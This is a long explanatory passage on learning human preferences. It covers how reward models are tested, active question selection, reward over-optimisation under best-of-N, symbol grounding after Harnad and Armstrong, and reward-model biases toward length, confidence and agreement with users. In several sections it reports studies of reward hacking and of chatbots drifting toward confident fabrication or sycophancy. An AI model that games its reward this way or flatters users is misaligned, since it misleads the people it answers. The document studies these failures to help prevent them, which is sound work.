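Held-out judgements are a good test for overfitting only if they differ enough from the training judgements. If a developer sets aside comparisons at random, the same topics, people and even replies will appear in both sets, and the test will be too easy.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that scores how well a movement achieves a written goal. Rewording the goals lowered its pairwise accuracy by only 0.002, but when the model was trained on drawer-opening and tested on drawer-closing, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. The paper attributes the drop to random movements, for which the true reward was almost always zero, and performance on expert movements held up better. A test that only reworded the goals would have missed this drop. A developer who wants a chatbot to handle both travel and medical questions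 should therefore hold out a whole topic from training and test on it.

Holding out all the labels from some people tests whether the function works for somebody who supplied none. Average accuracy can still hide a minority whose choices the function gets wrong, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that it can also hide errors on a group of prompts. Developers therefore need to report accuracy by group as well as overall.

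Transitivity can also leak test answers into the training set. Suppose somebody ranks ten replies, and the training set contains the nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. These imply which reply is preferred in each of the other 36 pairs. A lookup table that stores one number for each reply and fits the nine comparisons will get all 36 right, but it cannot score an eleventh reply. Developers can prevent this leak by removing every test pair that follows from a chain of training comparisons, or by holding out whole replies so that no such chain exists.

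Another check is to replace the training labels with coin tosses, refit the function and test it on the real held-out labels. Over many repetitions, accuracy should average 50 per cent. If it stays higher, some of the accuracy comes from something other than the training labels, perhaps the model's earlier training or settings chosen using the test pairs. A developer can also repeat this 99 times to see whether the real labels beat every random set, which would happen by luck alone about once in a hundred tries. Luo and colleagues used random flips as a similar check on MemReward.

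### How much a small test can show

Suppose an extension predicts 70 of 100 held-out comparisons correctly. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046

and 1.96 standard errors come to about 9 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent. Four times as many comparisons would halve the margin, and getting it down to 3 points would take about 900.

This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. If ten people made ten comparisons each, the extension's errors will tend to cluster by person. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, the margin grows to about 12 points.

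Choosing the best of many versions inflates its score. If a developer tests twenty extensions that predict no better than chance on the same 100 pairs and keeps the best, it will score about 59 per cent on average. A fair comparison of two extensions uses only the pairs where their predictions differ. If they differ on 20 of the 100 pairs and one is right on 13 of those, it leads by six percentage points, but 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 26 per cent of the time.

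*Calibration* is the match between predicted probabilities and results. When a reward model gives the predicted winner of a pair a probability of 0.8, it should be right about 80 per cent of the time. If a model gives 0.95 to every predicted winner but is right only 70 per cent of the time, dividing all its score gaps by 3.5 would bring the probabilities down to about 0.70. The ranking would stay the same, so measuring accuracy can't detect the overconfidence. A model that has fitted its training labels perfectly can be expected to be overconfident, and this does the most harm in self-training, where confident mistakes become labels.

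### Two extensions that pass the same tests

Suppose the 7:40 train is cancelled, and a chatbot can answer the question in four ways.

| Reply | Score for correctness | Score for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The 7:40 is cancelled." | 1 | 1 |
| "The 7:40 may be cancelled." | 1 | 0 |
| "The 7:40 is running." | 0 | 1 |
| "The 7:40 may be running." | 0 | 0 |

A dataset might contain 500 comparisons on many subjects in which the preferred reply is always correct and confident, like the top row, and the rejected reply is neither, like the bottom row. An extension that scores correctness and one that scores confidence would both match all 500 labels. They would also match any number of held-out labels from the same source, even on new topics and from new people, because every test pair has the same pattern. But they would give opposite answers about the two middle rows.

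A single question comparing a hesitant but true answer with a confident but false one would distinguish a preference for truth from a preference for confidence, assuming the annotator knows which answer is true. If 2 per cent of the pairs in the unlabelled pool are of this kind, a developer who picks pairs at random will need 50 questions on average to find the first one. *Active selection* means choosing questions for the information their answers would provide.

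Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep every set of weights (like the exchange rates in the train example) that fits the labels so far. Among the pairs that these weights don't all rank the same way, they ask about the one with the widest range of possible score gaps. The pairs differ in at most two features, so that a judge can see what the choice is about. But as the raw readings showed, extensions can disagree most about features that nobody cares about.

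Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, add that wide uncertainty is not a good enough reason to ask. Suppose a model estimates a score gap of 3 for one pair, give or take 2, and a gap of 0.2 for another, give or take 0.6. The larger uncertainty belongs to a pair whose order is already settled, since the gap must be between 1 and 5. Their rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

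margin of error − |estimated gap|

This gives −1 for the settled pair and 0.4 for the open one. In an idealised case with 100 unrelated questions, where 99 have a true gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 0.1, reducing the widest uncertainty takes on the order of 10,000 labels and their rule takes on the order of 200. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

However, a gap of 0.1 means that the person would choose the better reply only 52.5 per cent of the time. Most of the extra labels go towards settling a near-tie, which a chatbot could get wrong with little harm. Zhao and Jun report that their methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones on real and synthetic data, but they leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final chatbot. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is a system for testing how selection rules affect both the reward model and the final chatbot.

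### Does active selection beat random choice?

The evidence is mixed on whether active questions work better than random ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two for five ways of measuring uncertainty. Active questions were clearly better with an ensemble and two other methods, but no better with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network, or with the paper's own method.

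*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had almost no benefit over random sampling when training chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. In this form of DPO, the chatbot keeps producing new replies for a judge to compare. Active selection didn't reliably raise the share of comparisons the chatbot won, and each round took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that a modern model's own replies are so informative that a random sample teaches it enough.

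That result is weak evidence against asking about disagreements. Their rule picked the prompts where the chatbot was least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the *largest* gap in estimated reward. Zhao and Jun's formula would rank many of those pairs last. Models also supplied all the labels, which made the extra computing time look hard to justify. If each label took a person thirty seconds, the same delay might be worthwhile.

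Active selection did help in one fragile setting. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its average score on general ability tests by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The averages for random selection varied enormously between runs because only some runs collapsed.

A developer with a small budget has good reason to ask about specific disagreements, such as the one between correctness and confidence. Some questions should still be random, because disagreements can't expose a mistake that all the extensions share, and actively chosen pairs overrepresent hard cases, which makes them a poor test set. Zhao and Jun face a related difficulty with their more elaborate method. Its statistical bound fails if earlier answers influenced which questions came next, so they have to ask the whole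 list of questions again at the end to guarantee the method's accuracy.

### How optimisation finds the errors

The simplest way to steer a chatbot towards high scores is *best-of-N*, in which the chatbot writes N replies and sends the one with the highest score. That reply tends to be good, but the reward model also tends to overrate it. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent and have the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 100 replies will then score about 3.5 of these standard deviations above average, and about half of that lead will be error.

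The chatbot still improves in that example, but rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a confident fabrication, and a reward model that gives confident replies higher scores rates it above all the others.

| Replies to choose from | Chance of sending a fabrication |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

A test with 100 random comparisons would contain no fabrication about 82 per cent of the time. The reward model could easily pass it and still ruin a chatbot that searched hard enough for high-scoring replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term *reward-model generalisation gap* for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and on the optimised chatbot's replies.

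Choosing the best of even a handful of replies is harder than comparing two. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases, each with four replies written in different styles to suit different preferences. The best model ranked 70 per cent of pairs correctly but picked the right reply in only 49 per cent of best-of-N tests.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of stronger optimisation in 2022. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the comparisons, and other reward models learned from those labels. The researchers could then optimise a chatbot against a learned model and track what the gold model made of the results. They measured optimisation by the *KL divergence* K, which is zero for an unchanged chatbot and grows as its replies become less like the original ones. For best-of-N, K is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for ten replies and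 5.9 for a thousand. With d as the square root of K, the gold score for best-of-N followed

d(α − βd)

It rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the learned model's score keeps climbing. This is *reward over-optimisation*.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gain. With M comparisons, it grows roughly in proportion to

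√min(log M, K)

They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each, they found the number of replies, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on new prompts. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest model. A plain logarithm explained almost as much, 99.0 per cent, but the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better for the two larger models. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted badly for every model.

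If the formula is right, the benefit of extra labels grows very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4. The formula also implies that K should grow no faster than log M. For best-of-N, doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies roughly doubling the number of replies to choose from.

The explanation behind the formula warrants caution. The mathematical model treats the quality of each reply as independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about replies outside it. This makes the model equivalent to the lookup table, plus a single number for how often a labelled reply is relevant to a new prompt. In the experiment, every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so more comparisons always meant more prompts, and the gains may have come from the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences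 to future work.

A more direct approach is to collect new judgements on the optimised chatbot's replies and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation but that each round gains less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence that ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores can reduce the damage.

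The judge used in training can't detect the damage done by overfitting. When Oh and colleagues trained chatbots with a weak judge, some beat their starting versions in more than 90 per cent of that judge's comparisons but lost over 10 points on general ability tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

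Human checks of this kind need many comparisons, which is a problem when labels are scarce. Suppose people compare the chatbot with its original version at two stages of training, and the chatbot's true win rate falls from 55 to 50 per cent between them. With 100 comparisons at each stage, the measured change is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the decline would probably go unnoticed. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 770 comparisons per stage, more than the 500 labels used to train the reward model.

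## Tying the words in a label to things in the world

A developer who has recorded a choice between two replies has both replies, and can test whether a function predicts that choice. But many of the partial preferences that Armstrong wants to extend are sentences, such as "I wish I was rich". To extend this preference to every possible world, a system needs a way to find the speaker in each world and measure how rich that person is there. It also has to recognise that "I wish" introduces a situation the speaker is only imagining. Until something ties "I" and "rich" to things in the world, the system can't use the sentence to score any world.

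*Symbol grounding* means determining which things in the world a word or internal symbol refers to. Armstrong needs to ground the symbols in people's brains as well as the words in their sentences, because he locates preferences inside people's mental models. If some pattern of activity in the speaker's brain represents being rich, a system has to find that pattern and work out what it corresponds to in the world.

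### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a formal system could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning their readers give them. He compared such a system to a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Somebody who knows no Chinese could look up one character after another without ever learning which one refers to horses. An English dictionary is circular in the same way. It might explain "rich" as "having great wealth" and "wealth" as "riches". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the same point with the word "chair", whose meaning for us includes what we learn about chairs through our senses.

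The dictionary resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's argument covers neural networks as well as programs that manipulate symbols, while Harnad's covers only those programs. Harnad thought the problem could be solved.

Harnad's solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises, starts with perception. People can tell one sight or sound from another and identify what kind of thing each is. These abilities tie a small set of basic words directly to experience, and other words get their meaning from combinations of these. Somebody who already knows what "house", "own" and "rent" refer to can learn "landlord" from a definition. He therefore proposed a hybrid system, with a neural network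 to connect names to things and symbols to combine the names.

Philosophers still disagree about what would count as successfully tying words to things. The traditional question is how a system can acquire meaning when its central part only manipulates symbols. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) calls it unsatisfactory to reject every attempt in advance because nobody has answered that question, and looks for a clearer question.

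### Grounding as prediction

Armstrong's question is narrower. In *Bridging syntax and semantics empirically*, he complains that researchers ask how symbols might be grounded in theory, when they could be checking how well a particular symbol matches a particular concept. By his definition, a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the outside world, within a given set of environments, if knowing X lets us predict x well in those environments. One way to measure this is *mutual information*:

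I(X, x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

H(x) is the uncertainty about x in bits, and H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know X. If x is a yes-or-no question and the chance of a yes is p, then

H(x) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In *Syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*, Armstrong considers several ways to detect an intruder in a greenhouse, including an alarm that rings when the door opens and breaks a circuit, a heat-detecting camera, and a human guard who looks in from time to time. He gives no figures, so suppose somebody comes in through the door on 20 of 100 ordinary nights, and all three methods detect every visit and raise no false alarms. The uncertainty about whether an intruder comes on a given night is then 0.72 bits, and each signal removes all of it.

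The next example has 100 harder nights, again with 20 intruders. Ten climb in through a window, and on ten other nights the wind opens the door. Two intruders spray the camera's lens with paint that blocks infrared, and a bear sets off the camera twice. One intruder, disguised as a table, gets past the guard.

| Signal | Nights correct out of 100 | Uncertainty about intruders removed |
|---|---|---|
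| Door alarm | 80 | 12% |
| Heat camera | 96 | 68% |
| Guard | 99 | 89% |
| An alarm that never rings | 80 | 0% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because an alarm that never rings is right on 80 nights, as is the door alarm. The door alarm still removes all uncertainty about whether the door opened. If it stands for anything, it stands for an open door, though nobody could have told this from the ordinary nights.

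Armstrong includes the set of environments in the definition because, in these arguments, someone usually claims that X represents x and gives an example where it does, and a sceptic replies with one where it doesn't. He thinks this also explains why Searle denies that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Sunlight on the thermometer or a swapped wire is enough to make its reading wrong, so "current in the wire" describes what it measures better than "temperature" does. Even a superintelligent guard would fail in some absurdly complicated environment, so no symbol matches its object perfectly in every environment.

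People can also understand things they aren't keeping track of. A meteorologist who isn't interested in today's temperature still knows what sunlight does to a thermometer, and could find out the temperature if it mattered. To cover this case, Armstrong widened his definition to count an agent's symbol as grounded if the agent's *model* of it is reliable enough, in a wide variety of environments, for somebody else to use as evidence about the thing the symbol refers to.

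One reader objected that the definition takes the variables for granted. The reader argued that people understand cups by using them long before they have a word for them, so meaning comes before the symbol. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of where meaning comes from. It matters less for extending an adult's preferences, because the adult already has the word and a system only needs to know what the word refers to.

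### The web of connotations

Armstrong calls the concepts that vary with a symbol in ordinary experience its *web of connotations*. People with a lot of money tend to have large houses, expensive holidays and little fear of bills, so these belong to the web around "rich".

His example from machine learning is a neural network trained to separate pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. Its output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well. Within the training pictures, it makes no sense to ask which of the two it represents, because both words apply to exactly the same animals. A picture of a white cat or a black dog would separate them. The extensions in the last section that scored correctness and confidence were related in the same way.

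This is why a system can often extend a preference a short distance without knowing exactly what its words mean. Suppose one definition of "rich" uses savings, another uses house size, and they agree on 980 of the 1,000 people the speaker knows. Whatever the speaker means by "rich", the accuracy of the two definitions on these people can't differ by more than two percentage points. Armstrong argues that partial preferences mostly concern normal human experience, where strongly correlated symbols are nearly interchangeable. His empirical kind of grounding can therefore be good enough for these preferences even if the traditional problem stays unsolved.

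The web also changes over time. "Has fur" used to be more strongly connected to "cat", and "gives birth to live young" could lose its connection if people start breeding cats in artificial wombs.

The web of connotations also differs between judges. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes meets a purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces. Purple is halfway between red and blue, so colour, the robot's strongest connotation, doesn't help. Its next strongest is sharp edges, which makes the object more like a red cube. Suppose the robot gives colour a weight of 5, edges 3 and roundness 2. The cube then gets 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 and the egg gets 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. If we swap the last two weights, the egg scores higher by the same margin, although both robots would sort ordinary eggs and cubes identically. A person's preference therefore depends on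 their own web of connotations, and a general dictionary of associations may give the wrong one.

### Overfitted grounding

If a symbol counts as grounded when it predicts a feature of the world, somebody can cheat by searching for variables that happen to predict well. Armstrong calls this "symbol grounding overfitting", and it can happen in choosing either the symbol or the feature it is matched to.

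One can invent something in the outside world for a symbol to refer to. The guard at the greenhouse makes mistakes about intruders, but never about "an intruder the guard can see, or a mannequin that fools the guard, or a gas that makes the guard imagine someone". One could also record the state of a nearby waterfall each time the guard believes there is an intruder, and declare that the belief refers to those states. Armstrong takes the waterfall example from an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. With enough states and a long enough definition, anything can stand for anything, because the definition supplies the whole correspondence. Armstrong's remedy is to penalise complicated definitions and to insist on outside variables that make sense without reference to what is in the agent's head.

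A researcher can search inside a person's brain for a signal that matches a label such as "rich". Suppose the researcher shows somebody ten people, five of them rich, and measures 5,000 yes-or-no signals in the viewer's brain that have nothing to do with wealth. If each signal is as likely to be on as off, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten cases, so about five of the 5,000 will match by luck and look like the brain's symbol for "rich". The researcher can rule out nearly all of these accidental matches by testing ten more people, because the chance that even one of the 5,000 signals matches all twenty cases is about 1 in 200.

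Testing on new cases does not rule out another kind of contrived variable. A superintelligence with access to everything a person sees and hears could estimate the temperature far more accurately than the person, who just feels that it is "kinda hot". This estimate is a function of the person's internal state and would still predict well in new situations, but the person doesn't use it. A system that took the estimate as the person's concept would ground the preference in the superintelligence's understanding of the person's senses.

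Armstrong therefore warns against choosing either variable by how well it correlates with the other. The inner variable should come from studying how people use the concept, for instance from what happens in the brain when somebody hears the question "are you feeling hot?" and answers yes. Correlation then tests whether the two variables match. He allows occasional exceptions, such as comparing somebody's idea of a swan with both "swan" and "white swan" to learn whether that person counts black swans as swans.

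### Positive conscious experiences

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to turn groups of partial preferences into full ones. Wei Dai replied that he didn't see how this was even close to possible. Some of his own partial preferences are for positive conscious experiences to exist. To extend them to all possible worlds, he would have to determine whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having such an experience, which he called "a very hard philosophical problem".

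Dai suggested another route. People seem to work out what they mean by a phrase like "positive conscious experience" by doing philosophy, so if we understood how that works, we might be able to program or teach an AI system to do it. He cited his post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions they have no established method for answering.

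Armstrong conceded that standard machine learning is "not up to the task yet, at all". But he said the problem belonged in the part of his agenda on symbol grounding, especially the web of connotations, and not in the part on collecting and generalising preferences. He added that it might not be necessary to complete partial preferences before combining them.

Classifying the problem this way is reasonable, because once a system knows which things have positive experiences, a preference for more of them is easy to extend. But the problem remains just as hard, and Armstrong's own method has particular trouble with it. Somebody can go inside the greenhouse and count the people, or look at a bank statement to check whether someone is "rich". Testing a symbol for conscious experience by how well it predicts would require an independent record of which systems are conscious, which Dai said he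 lacked.

The web of connotations offers a partial substitute. In awake, healthy adults, pleasant experiences go together with smiling, saying that one is happy and certain brain activity. A system could use any of these to extend Dai's preference to another such adult. But it could not tell which of them matters in a being that has only some of them, and a preference about every possible physical system covers many such beings.

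### The AI system's own symbols

A second reader pointed out that both the person's symbols and those of the AI system that acts on the finished utility function need grounding. The AI system has its own model of the world, body and possible actions. If its internal symbol for "rich" refers to something different from the person's, it will behave wrongly even if the preference was recorded correctly. The reader noted that an AI system trained on a game gets this grounding almost automatically, from its contact with the game, and asked whether Armstrong had an equivalent for the real world. Another reader asked what inputs the utility function would take and whether they would include the AI system's own internal state, and doubted that the project could make progress without an answer.

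A person's errors and an AI system's errors can add up. Suppose the person's concept of "rich" and the AI system's each classify 90 per cent of people correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the two agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of people. They would agree more often if both mistook flashy spending for wealth, but neither would be more accurate. High agreement between a person and an AI system is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

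In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), Armstrong says that one agent would regard another's symbol as perfectly grounded only if it adopted the other's estimate as its own in every possible history. He considers this far too strong, since it means always trusting the other's judgement above one's own, and settles for imperfect grounding that people check by experience.

Solving both halves probably wouldn't make partial preferences unnecessary, because knowing what "rich" refers to doesn't reveal how much somebody wants to be rich, or what they would give up for it. The second reader also wondered whether it would, since one could then write human values directly in the AI system's symbols.

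Some researchers doubt that a system trained on text has any grounded symbols. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a system does not represent what its symbols mean if only statistical associations connect its representations, with no link to physical things or experience. By Armstrong's standard, whether a symbol is grounded varies from symbol to symbol and has to be tested. When a preference is about texts, the system has direct access to some of what the preference refers to. For example, it can tell from a reply about the 7:40 train whether the reply is short, but it needs a link to the railway to tell whether the reply's strike warning is true.

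### Rubrics, classifiers and judges

Chatbot developers need a procedure that decides whether a word such as "helpful" or "polite" fits a new reply.

A *rubric* replaces the word with narrower questions and gives points for each. A rubric for helpful answers to the train question might give 3 points for saying whether the 7:40 will run, 2 for mentioning the strike and 1 for using fewer than fifty words. If all the replies say whether the train will run, reply A gets 6 points, E gets 5 and B gets 4. The woman's first two judgements left the order of E and B open, but the rubric's writer put E first by giving more points for mentioning the strike than for brevity.

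A rubric is like Harnad's dictionary in that it explains a word with more words. It helps because people are more likely to agree on whether a reply has fewer than fifty words than on whether it is helpful. A person or a model still has to read the reply and answer the rubric's questions.

A *concept classifier* uses examples instead of a definition. People mark some replies as polite and others as not, and the developer trains a model, often a linear probe like the one Galatolo and Beloucif used for preferences, to predict the marks. This ties the word "polite" directly to the examples, but also to anything else that varied with politeness in them. If the polite examples were mostly long, the classifier may partly detect length. Testing it on new replies from the same source would not reveal this, so the developer also needs to test it on short polite replies and long rude ones.

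The third option is to give a language model the word, perhaps with a rubric, and ask for a verdict. This *language-model judge* needs no examples from the person who supplied the word, but it applies the word as it learned to in training, which may differ from how that person uses it.

The practical meaning of a written principle depends on the model that applies it. In tests by Clifford and colleagues, two models agreed on a principle's verdict 72 per cent of the time, while one model agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time. If each model's errors are random and equally common, two models that interpreted a principle identically would agree as often as one agrees with itself. On that assumption, the gap suggests that the two models' usual verdicts are opposite on about 14 per cent of the pairs.

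Those figures come from comparing models with each other, and two models can make the same misreading. Movva and colleagues came closer to a test against people by comparing the features with annotators' own explanations. The match was about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

If we treat "better" as the label, Galatolo and Beloucif's results also let us compare examples with words. Their probes learned from examples, while their language-model judges relied on instructions. Only the probes clearly beat chance on the human choices in HH-RLHF, so examples were more useful than the word for predicting what those people chose.

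A developer can run a more direct check by asking the person who supplied a word to apply it to new cases. Suppose a woman marks 10 of 100 new replies as condescending, and a judge also marks 10, of which 5 are the same. They agree on 90 replies, but a judge that never used the word would also agree with her on 90. By the measure from the greenhouse example, this judge removes only 19 per cent of the uncertainty about what she would call condescending. Asking her to mark the same replies again a week later would show how consistent she is, and the judge should not be expected to match her more closely than she matches herself.

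## How labels built on symbols fail in new cases

A model can apply a word correctly to every reply in the training data and still mislabel a new kind of reply. This often happens because the model has learned something that usually accompanied the concept rather than the concept.

### Length in place of helpfulness

If most helpful replies in a dataset are long, a reward model can predict most labels by measuring length. This becomes a problem when a question calls for a short answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that reward models can favour, including paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. Probes have the same weakness. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that looks for human traits in AI systems, warns that a probe for deception may respond to role play, high-stakes vocabulary or a villainous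 character.

Overall accuracy hides the problem when the correlate is usually right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about pictures and tend to favour the more informative answer. In the original data, informativeness pointed to the wrong answer in 32 per cent of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50 per cent, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge would score about the same, 66 per cent on the original data and 52 per cent on the altered data, if it got 92 per cent of the pairs right when informativeness pointed to the right answer and 12 per cent when it pointed to the wrong one.

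Developers can fix the test by including enough pairs in which the correlate misleads. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs from LMArena in which one reply is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the person preferred the shorter one. A reward model that always picks the longer reply scores zero on this set. But one that always picks the shorter reply scores 100 per cent, so a developer also needs pairs in which the longer reply is better.

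That second kind of error does occur. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. The oldest model did no better than chance at choosing between the two shorter answers, but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long replies, and seem to have created a preference for short ones.

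All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the correct answer began with that phrase, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent.

### Removing a correlate

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases from finished reward models. To find the direction for length, they averaged the model's activations over the padded correct answers, subtracted the average over the short correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations h for every reply:

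h′ = h − (p · h)p

If h is (3, 4) and the length direction p is (1, 0), the corrected activations are (0, 4). On RewardBench 2, a general test, removing the length direction reduced the correlation between length and score in the oldest model from 0.61 to 0.07. The average accuracy of the five models on that test fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The practical benefit was small. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the correction raised their average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

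The method can also remove something useful. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model favoured and whether it had the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

Fein and colleagues could not fix reward models' tendency to agree with the user by removing the direction for agreement. They took questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the direction reduced agreement with mistaken users, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

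Giving a correlate such as length its own weight doesn't isolate it. Oprea and Bâra add length to their reward model as a separate number. A developer could set that number's weight to zero, but the model can still estimate length from the text, which it also takes as input.

A correction that works on the test set can still push a chatbot towards a different correlate. Suppose a chatbot writes four kinds of reply, and its developer adds a length penalty that multiplies the odds of each short reply against each long one by nine.

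| Kind of reply | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40% | 8% |
| Long and confident | 10% | 2% |
| Short and hedged | 10% | 18% |
| Short and confident | 40% | 72% |

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a length penalty shortened the replies of a real chatbot with 3 billion parameters, as intended, but also made it overconfident. The share of confident replies rose from 50 to 74 per cent, although the penalty doesn't measure confidence. The chatbot also did worse on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended quiz questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused the changes.

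Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward, because a chatbot optimised against the corrected reward model writes replies that are not in the set. They examined 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out the other two outcomes. They recommend optimising at least two chatbots against the corrected reward model and reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with users alongside correctness. This takes far more resources than a fixed test and detects only the correlates that testers choose to measure.

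### Swapped symbols and correct labels

A *neuro-symbolic* system has a neural network that recognises concepts and a fixed rule that turns them into a label. Suppose the rule is to reject a reply if it is rude or false, and the training data include only an "accept" or "reject" label for each reply. The network gives each reply one of three symbols, "fine", "rude" or "false". Four ways of assigning these symbols to the three kinds of reply fit all the labels.

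| Reply | Label | Intended symbol | Swapped | All "rude" | All "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and true | accept | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| Rude but true | reject | rude | false | rude | false |
| Polite but false | reject | false | rude | rude | false |

Emanuele Marconato and colleagues call the three wrong assignments *reasoning shortcuts* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). In one of their examples, a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can confuse the two and still stop every time. The confusion becomes dangerous when a new rule lets the car pass red lights in an emergency.

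More labels of the same kind can't expose a shortcut, because all four assignments predict them perfectly. The developer has to inspect the symbols or use them in a different rule. For instance, a comedy site might accept rude replies but reject false ones. Training on both rules leaves only the intended assignment. This works if the developer can find a second rule that separates the confused symbols and can afford labels for it.

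People can also label the symbols directly. If they mark some true but rude replies as "rude", the intended assignment and the all-"rude" one both still fit, so they have to mark some false replies as well. This brings back some of the labelling the rule was meant to save. Requiring a second network to reconstruct the reply from its symbols takes less labelling. This penalizes the two assignments that merge rude and false replies, but not the swap, which loses no information.

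Marconato and colleagues analysed these remedies, along with networks that process each concept separately, and concluded that reasoning shortcuts are difficult to deal with. In 2024, Marconato and another group of colleagues published BEARS, a method with a more modest aim. It trains an ensemble whose members fit the same labels with different concepts. If half the members use the intended symbols and half use the swapped ones, the ensemble rejects a rude reply with full confidence but gives "rude" and "false" a probability of one half each. BEARS made several systems less confident about the affected concepts without reducing the accuracy of their labels. People can use that lower confidence to choose which symbols to label, though BEARS doesn't find the right assignment itself.

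### Extra information in a concept score

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an input on a list of named concepts, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Developers use it to see and correct the reasons for a prediction. However, the scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and their exact values can carry information unrelated to the concept, an effect researchers call *leakage*.

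Suppose the only concept is politeness, all the replies are polite, and the person likes the long ones. The first stage gives the short replies 0.91 for politeness and the long ones 0.97. The second stage can then predict whether the person will like a reply with

σ(50 × (score − 0.94))

where σ turns a number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Long replies get 0.82 and short ones 0.18. A developer who reads the scores would conclude that this person cares a great deal about politeness, but the model is using the score to measure length. If a new set of replies includes rude ones, or if the first stage changes slightly, the predictions can fail.

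Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model scored each image on two concepts, whether it was a 4 and whether it was a 5. It then had to use those scores to separate odd from even digits among images of the other eight digits. None of these images was a 4 or a 5, so correct yes-or-no answers would have left the model guessing, but with the scores it did better than chance. The scores presumably recorded how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5, which gives some information about its shape.

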